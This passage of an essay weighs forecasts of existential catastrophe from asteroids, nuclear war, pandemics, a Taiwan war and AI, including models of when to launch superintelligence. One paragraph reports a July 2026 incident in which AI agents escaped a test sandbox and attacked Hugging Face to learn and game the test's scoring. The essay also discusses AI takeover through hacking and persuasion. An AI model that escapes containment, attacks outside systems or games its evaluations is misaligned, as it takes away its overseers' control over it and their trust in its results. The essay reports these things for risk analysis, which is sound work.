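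The obvious weakness of judging the risk from past survival is that only survivors can do it. Suppose that on 99% of planets like Earth, an impact kills the ancestors of any intelligent species before it appears. The species on the remaining 1% would all find an unbroken line of ancestors and might conclude that impacts are harmless. Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom named this bias the *anthropic shadow* in 2010. Some evidence avoids this bias. The Moon's craters would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived, and a telescope can find a dangerous asteroid before it hits.

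The survival record is also a poor guide to lesser disasters. Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, objects that it doesn't reflect how fragile modern civilization is. The early humans who survived Toba didn't depend on electricity grids or shipping routes. Baum suggests treating even 100-meter asteroids as potentially catastrophic for the world, and those are far more common than asteroids that could cause extinction. Even so, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% for natural catastrophes adds almost nothing to the total.

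### Nuclear war

There is no long record of nuclear war, so forecasters have to decide what to count. Some participants in the tournament counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Others counted zero, because those bombs killed far less than a tenth of humanity or because they thought a world war was a special case. One team noted that such choices can change the estimate tenfold or more.

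Going 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly chance were 3.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Some forecasters used a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which divides three by the number of uneventful years to get an upper limit. This gives 3.9% a year, about 35 times the nuclear experts' estimate, so the record since 1945 can't show that the true rate is as low as 0.1%. Survivorship distorts this record less than the geological one, because most people would have survived a war that killed a tenth of humanity and could have recorded it.

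Near misses are further evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. *The Precipice* describes one from October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had been out of radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The temperature on board was between 45 and 60°C, and men were fainting from carbon dioxide. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by most accounts its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to use it until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

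Some forecasters listed incidents like this and gave each a probability of ending in nuclear war. If there were ten in 77 years and each had a 1% chance, the chance of nuclear war would be about 0.13% a year, or 1.3% if each had a 10% chance. There is no way to test which probability is closer, and governments may still be keeping other incidents secret.

The largest survey of expert judgment so far, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The typical participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys, but few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

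The experts' rate is about twice the one from the tournament, which makes sense because their threshold was ten million deaths rather than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. The superforecasters' answers are less consistent. Their median was 1.83% by 2050 for the higher threshold in 2022, but 1% by 2045 for the lower one in 2024. The groups were not identical and the end dates differ by five years, but any war that kills 800 million people also kills ten million. The discrepancy suggests that these medians could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

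The death toll of a nuclear war is as uncertain as its likelihood. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as *nuclear winter*. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another research team expects much less soot and milder effects. Several participants in the tournament suspected that some of the researchers behind the gloomier models were campaigning for disarmament, but conceded that frightening results might equally have led those researchers to campaign.

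Extinction would take far more, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people also live on remote islands and in the Arctic. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update, Ord repeats that he knows of no scientific pathway from today's arsenals to extinction and no solid account of how a nuclear war would permanently end civilization. But he thinks the danger has grown since the book, because of the war in Ukraine and because arsenals will probably expand. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, because the most extreme warming now looks less likely.

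### Engineered pandemics

History gives some basis for estimating the risk from natural diseases. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Williams reports that forecasters in the tournament usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would give a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. They gave natural pathogens a much lower chance, about 4% among superforecasters and 8% among experts, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease alone could cause extinction, since it would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilize nearly all of them.

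Forecasters have almost no history of engineered pathogens to extrapolate from. No known biological attack has killed as many as 100,000 people. Pessimists argue that the equipment is getting cheaper and the necessary skill more common, so a small group could one day do what only a state can do now. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon and killed people with nerve gas. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research toward *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, because immune systems might not recognize them. Optimists reply that a disease can't be aimed, so armies have little use for one, and that making a pathogen both deadly and contagious may be very hard.

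Neither side can check its reasoning against a set of past cases, so the estimates are far apart. The experts' chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 100 times the superforecasters'. Ord's figure is more than 300 times the superforecasters', but it covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. RAND (2024), in a review of six global threats for the US Department of Homeland Security, promised estimates of likelihood only "where feasible".

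The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that neither states nor other groups would kill 100,000 people with a biological weapon by 2050, yet they gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe at least 8,000 times larger by 2100. This might be because most of the danger comes after 2050, or from laboratory accidents. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have been thinking of causes the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen. If the 3% includes risk from AI, a forecaster who adds a separate estimate for AI would count that risk twice.

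The institute kept the questions about biological catastrophe out of the main tournament because it worried that discussing them might give somebody dangerous ideas. The participants therefore never debated these forecasts or wrote down their reasons.

### A war over Taiwan and other delays

The disaster most likely to slow AI research is probably a war over Taiwan, which could kill far less than a tenth of humanity. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the island had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, and that replacing its contract factories if they were permanently lost would take at least three years and $350 billion. The association represents American chip companies, which wanted subsidies for factories at home, so it had a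 reason to stress the danger. But three years may be optimistic. TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, took more than four years to start producing chips in Arizona after announcing a factory there, even with its engineers in Taiwan available to help. That factory has since slightly reduced the world's dependence on the island.

Losing new chips for three years might delay AI by less than three years, because developers would keep the chips they already had and could go on improving their algorithms. Effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing roughly threefold. If the stock of chips stopped growing for three years and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would rise 27-fold instead of about 1,200-fold. Once growth returned to its old rate, AI would be about 19 months behind where it would have been. The delay would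 be longer if research on algorithms also slowed, which is likely because researchers need chips for their experiments.

The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. Spread evenly over six years, that is almost 5% a year. The superforecasters whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on had given 14% over five years, or 3% a year. Both rates are dozens of times higher than the rates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. They matter even for forecasts of the near future, because at 5% a year the chance of an invasion within two years is about 10%. An invasion might leave the factories undamaged, but they would still need foreign machines, materials and customers.

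The median expert thought an invasion of Taiwan would also roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. A forecaster who treats such a war as only a delay therefore misses part of its effect.

Other shocks may hardly slow the research. Ord puts the death toll of Covid at more than 25 million, but OpenAI released GPT-3 in the pandemic's first year, and AI kept advancing through the rest of it. Programmers can work from home more easily than most people. A pathogen that killed 1% of humanity would cause about three times as many deaths. The superforecasters' probabilities for natural and engineered pathogens that deadly add up to nearly 8% by 2100, or 0.1% a year, and the experts' to about 18%, or 0.26% a year. Such a disease might close chip factories for months, though probably not for years.

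### Whether industry would recover

A disaster worse than these shocks but short of extinction would permanently stop the research only if the survivors could never rebuild. Industry has never collapsed worldwide, so arguments about recovery depend on comparisons and on what the survivors would have left to work with.

A catastrophe would probably leave many survivors. If 90% of humanity died, about 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as lived in 1750, just before the Industrial Revolution. They would have libraries, refined metal in every ruined city, and machines to copy, and they would know which inventions were possible. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans within a few years, but Europe's states and cities survived.

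The indigenous states of the Americas, however, did not recover from the epidemics brought by Europeans, which killed 90% of the indigenous population according to an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Conquest explains much of their failure to recover, and the survivors of a worldwide disaster would face no conquerors from outside. But they might fight each other, and a nuclear war would leave them much less able to cope with the next epidemic or famine.

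A shortage of fuel could also slow recovery from a collapse. The first industrial countries burned coal that lay near the surface, and people have since used much of it. William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilization would probably recover even from a very severe collapse, but that burning the remaining accessible coal would make recovery harder. Survivors could use charcoal and water power instead, though it is unclear whether these could support large-scale heavy industry.

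To resume AI research, survivors would have to rebuild much more than farms and steelworks. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, using parts from suppliers in many countries. A factory for such chips costs tens of billions of dollars and has to sell to a huge market, which 800 million poor people might not provide. Getting from the first transistor to GPT-4 took about 75 years. Survivors with textbooks might do it faster, but having fewer people and less money would slow them down. A severe collapse could therefore easily delay human-level machines beyond 2100 without preventing them.

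Dividing the chance that tournament participants gave to extinction by the chance they gave to catastrophe gives some idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to be final. The superforecasters' answers imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would lead to extinction, and the experts' answers imply about one in 15. For engineered pathogens, the ratios were one in 80 and one in three. These figures leave out collapse without recovery, which the tournament didn't ask about.

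If one catastrophe in ten ends research for good, the rate of these final disasters is between 0.008% and 0.016% a year. A median forecast of 2042 for human-level machines corresponds to an average wait of 23 years, so the chance that a final disaster comes first is less than half a percent. Even if every catastrophe were final, the chance would be only about 2% to 4%. A rate of 1% a year would have much larger effects, but a forecaster who used it would have to think that the tournament's experts had underestimated the danger at least sixfold and that no catastrophe would leave survivors able to rebuild.

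### The silent sky and simulated worlds

Two arguments for pessimism don't examine any particular danger. Hanson proposed one in *The Great Filter* (1998). The universe contains an enormous number of planets, and a civilization that spread between the stars should be visible from far away, yet astronomers see none. At least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilization must therefore be extremely unlikely, and Hanson called this step the Great Filter. If life and intelligence arise easily, the unlikely step must still be ahead, and humanity will probably fail at it.

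The main reply is that the unlikely step may be in the past. Nobody knows how often life begins, and life may begin so rarely that Earth has the only civilization in the observable universe. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given this uncertainty, the lack of any sign of other civilizations is unsurprising and gives little reason to expect disaster. Even a filter in the future need not stop AI research, because a civilization could build human-level machines and fail centuries later, before it reached another star.

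The other argument is Bostrom's simulation argument, which Prinz used to predict a catastrophe. Bostrom's original version, from 2003, concludes only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at humanity's stage die out before they can run vast numbers of simulated minds, almost none of those that survive choose to run them, or people like us are almost certainly living in a simulation. Someone who doesn't believe the last two has to conclude that nearly every civilization like ours dies out early.

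But the argument gives no reason to think early extinction is more likely than the other two possibilities, and Bostrom did not claim to know which is true. Someone who thinks advanced civilizations would have little interest in simulating their ancestors can accept the argument without becoming more pessimistic. Such simulations would also take far more computing power than matching one human mind, so a civilization could build human-level machines and still die out before it could simulate its past.

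## Machine intelligence as the danger and as the protection

A forecaster can treat an asteroid impact and the arrival of a human-level machine as separate events and ask which comes first. Adding AI to the list of dangers takes more than another catastrophe rate, because the machine could itself cause a catastrophe or prevent one that would otherwise have happened. I. J. Good expected it to protect people. His 1965 paper opens with the words "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." A forecast that is conditional on survival assumes that people must survive to build the machine, but Good thought they also needed the machine in order to survive.

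Gizmodo notes that writers who quote Good's passage on the intelligence explosion usually leave out that sentence and his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A machine that isn't already docile may have no reason to explain how to control it, so its builders have to solve much of the control problem before they can ask for its help. Six years earlier, Good had written in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that an explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

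Good later changed his mind about the opening sentence. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk that Good's sentence combines. People face a *state risk*, such as the danger of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist, for as long as they remain in some condition, so their total risk grows with time. They face a *step risk* once, during a transition such as switching on the first superintelligence, and its size depends on how well they have prepared. Ord calls this a transition risk.

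Suppose the state risk of a final catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1% a year, and a superintelligence that works as intended would eliminate that risk. Waiting 20 years then carries about a 2% risk of catastrophe (1 − 0.999²⁰), so the delay improves the overall chance of survival only if it lowers the step risk by more than about 2 percentage points. If the step risk today is 10%, the chance of surviving an immediate launch is 90%. The chance of surviving both the delay and a later launch is 98% × (1 − the new step risk), which is above 90% if the new step risk is below 8.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other state risks and for an initial step risk of 30%.

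| Background risk per year | Chance of catastrophe during a 20-year delay | The delay pays if it cuts a 10% step risk to below | The delay pays if it cuts a 30% step risk to below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 29.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8.2% | 28.6% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 18% | never pays | 14.4% |

At a risk of 1% a year, waiting 20 years would be a mistake even if it eliminated a machine's 10% step risk. But the estimates from the 2022 tournament and from Ord are nearer the top two rows, where a 20-year delay adds little risk and could be worthwhile if developers use it to make the machine safer.

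The physicist Damon Binder turned this trade-off into a rule for how long to wait. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best moment to launch is when the chance of a safe launch stops growing faster, in proportion, than the background risk eats it away. If the background risk is *c* a year and the step risk shrinks at a steady rate *r*, that moment comes when the step risk has fallen to

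*c*/(*c* + *r*).

If the step risk starts at 10% and halves every five years, *r* is 13.9% a year. With *c* at 0.1%, developers should wait 19 years, until the step risk is 0.7%. With *c* at 1%, they should wait only three years and accept a step risk of 6.7%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The calculation depends on a superintelligence ending every other danger. If it only halved them, a delay would add half as much risk, because people would face the other half whether or not they waited. The calculation also holds the background risk constant, but AI just short of human level might raise it during the wait, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. And a delay by careful developers may only let careless ones catch up, which could raise the step risk.

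### The case for speed

A delay looks worse if staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Aschenbrenner found that faster growth adds to the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even a short stagnation could do lasting harm.

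In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) gave two reasons why speeding up all technology together could lower the total risk. First, people would spend less time at each level of technology. If humanity has to pass through ten dangerous levels, each with a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 10% when each level takes ten years and about 5% when each takes five. Second, richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk could first rise and then fall as they grow, a pattern they call an existential risk *Kuznets curve*. In a later version, they concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

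This is a good argument against stagnation, but it gives less support to building superintelligence quickly. The example with ten levels works because the danger is a state risk. If each level brought a 1% chance of disaster when people first reached it, the total would be about 10% however fast people moved through the levels. Much of the danger from superintelligence seems to be of that kind. The result also applies to growth in every sector at once. A race in AI alone could bring its dangers before the extra wealth and safety technology arrive.

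Aschenbrenner allowed for a bleaker case, in which risk rises steeply with the size of the economy, research yields less and less, and an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries spend money on weapons and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and will keep doing so however rich they become. If he is right, wealth alone won't reduce the risk.

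Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a stronger case for speed by counting the deaths of individuals. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them. Bengio has described the present course as "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment.

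His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the figure would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result relies on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

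Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. His formula for the best launch date can be rearranged to look much like Binder's. People should launch when the step risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, 2.5%, and *m*₁ is the chance after a successful launch, 0.07%. If the step risk halves every five years, the cut-off is about 15%. A machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone should then be launched at once, although Binder's rule says to wait 19 years on the same figures. Starting from a 50% risk, Bostrom's formula recommends a wait of about nine years. The two answers differ because an individual's background risk is 25 times the 0.1% assumed for humanity.

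Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, and including this reluctance in the model makes the best launch date somewhat later. Accounting for people who are old, sick or poor makes it earlier, since they have less to lose and can't wait as long. Unless the initial risk is extreme, very slow safety progress also favors an early launch, because waiting does little to reduce the risk.

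### The case for delay

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising argument for delay. They argue that developers train neural networks instead of designing them, so developers can't inspect a network's goals, and those goals may differ from the ones it was trained for once it can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban. Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building one eventually, after a very long delay.

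If they are nearly right, the calculation hardly depends on the background rate. With a step risk of 95% and a background risk of 1% a year, a 20-year delay still improves the odds of survival if it brings the step risk below 94%. The chance of surviving an immediate launch is so low that a small gain in safety outweighs 20 years of background risk. Someone who puts the step risk at 5% could reject this reasoning and still prefer delay for the sake of people who might live later.

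Bostrom's 2026 model gives future people no weight. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent every later generation from existing, whereas a delay would take almost nothing from those generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he had planned to analyze this side too but had set it aside for work that "might never get done". When readers objected, he replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The 97% cut-off therefore depends on one moral assumption, and it would be a mistake to cite it as his advice.

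Medical progress made without superintelligence could weaken the case for haste, even for people alive today. Bostrom grants that if a treatment were expected to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone the launch of superintelligence for 50 years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away. He doesn't estimate the probability of the breakthrough, although it could change the best launch date more than many of the factors he models in detail.

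Binder concluded that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always make people safer. Suppose a developer will launch any machine whose risk of killing everyone is below 15%, and a new technique lowers its machine's risk from 50% to 14%. The developer will now launch a machine that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, exposing everyone to a 14% chance of death.

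The two sides come closest to agreeing on a short pause late in development. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study it directly. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his models, the best course is therefore often to hurry toward AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026) gives a similar summary in *Import AI 445*, that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

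That plan assumes that developers can study the finished system safely, but an incident in July 2026 casts doubt on this. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report from SMARTmania, describes how OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to game it. With a far more capable system, the test could be the moment of greatest danger. A late pause also requires a developer with a large enough lead. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, so such a pause would be short.

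A pause can also do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, letting AI advance suddenly when it ends. Work may move to secret programs or to the least cooperative states, and a temporary pause may become permanent. These dangers depend on how governments design the pause, so they are stronger reasons to avoid a badly designed pause than to reject delay altogether.

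AI researchers are almost evenly divided over which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% chose faster development, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Both cases depend on the size of the step risk, and estimates of that risk differ even more than estimates of the dates. The table gives medians, except for Ord's figure.

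| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same | no date | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | the same | 2100 | 12% |
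| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | the same | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | the same | 2100 | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI | about a century | 10% |

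The AI Impacts question is quoted most often and is also the easiest to misquote. It covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expects people to survive under machine rule should count that outcome. It has no deadline and isn't conditional on human-level machines existing, so a respondent who thinks such machines will never arrive could answer 0% without believing that they would be safe.

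The median doubled between the last two rounds, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in the middle of the group can move the median from 5% to 10%. Wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, twice the median for the question about AI advances in general, even though the general question includes loss of control.

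In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the researchers in the newest round gave answers from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The mean, about 18%, is the relevant figure for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. Someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless will prefer the median.

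The tournament's AI experts gave extinction caused by AI eight times the probability that superforecasters did, but both groups thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or pathogens. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, so their figure may be too low. They could still be right that machines won't kill everyone, since forecasting AI test scores is a different problem from forecasting extinction.

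In September 2026 several people inside the AI companies gave higher or nearer estimates. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was speaking for himself and considered the risk from present models low. Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, with no date, and called that "ridiculously high".

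The most alarming estimates rest on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who shared Williams's view but thought a slowdown likely would give a much lower unconditional figure. Nanda and Irving were interviewed for a series whose makers admit, according to SMARTmania, that their sample is unrepresentative, with too many members of safety teams.

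Estimates of the risk can depend more on who answers than on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate between 40% and 60% before the discussion. The question resembled the one from AI Impacts, but it asked about "unimpeded" AI, and people had chosen to attend an event about the danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the median answer of 241 language models. This does not independently confirm the survey, since the models learned from text in which people discuss the same estimates.

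### Disasters before and after human level

One cannot simply subtract these percentages from a forecast of when machines will reach human level, because a catastrophe affects that forecast only if it happens first. If someone uses a narrow AI system to design a virus in 2032 and the pandemic closes the laboratories, it interrupts the research just as a war would. But a forecast that machines will reach human level in 2040 would still be correct if they did so and then killed everyone in 2045.

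Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 possible futures, machines match human minds by 2100, and that in 90 of those they later cause a catastrophe. In another 20, an AI disaster ends the research first, and in the remaining 80 something else keeps machines from reaching that level by 2100. The chance of an AI catastrophe is then 11%, but the chance that the machines arrive is still 90%. Of the 110 AI catastrophes, only the 20 early ones belong in the catastrophe rate that a forecaster combines with a forecast conditional on avoiding catastrophe. Machines that protect people also do so only after they arrive, so their protection improves what follows without making their arrival more likely.

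Published estimates rarely separate AI disasters that come before machines match human minds from those that come after. LEAP's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, gives a rough idea of the earlier risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw a 0.08% chance in that scenario that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is less than 0.02% a year, well below the nuclear experts' rate for a catastrophe of the same size. In the rapid scenario the figure is 1%, but the disaster could come before or after machines match human minds.

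Smaller disasters look far more likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changes. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a purely financial loss could be that large without stopping any research. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

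Public reaction to such an event could still delay human-level machines. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would not necessarily slow research, because the company could keep using the system internally. A halt after a serious accident would slow research, but it might also lower the step risk if developers used the time well.

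Uneven abilities make it harder to separate disasters that come before HLMI from those that come after. HLMI covers every task, but a machine might need only a few skills, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research, to take control. If a system with those skills killed everyone while machines were still worse than humans at plumbing, it would have interrupted progress toward HLMI, even though it was already superhuman at the skills it needed. The more uneven AI is, the more of its danger comes before the HLMI date. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume undisrupted science, and so to set that earlier danger aside, which means a survey date for HLMI can't be read as the date when the danger begins.
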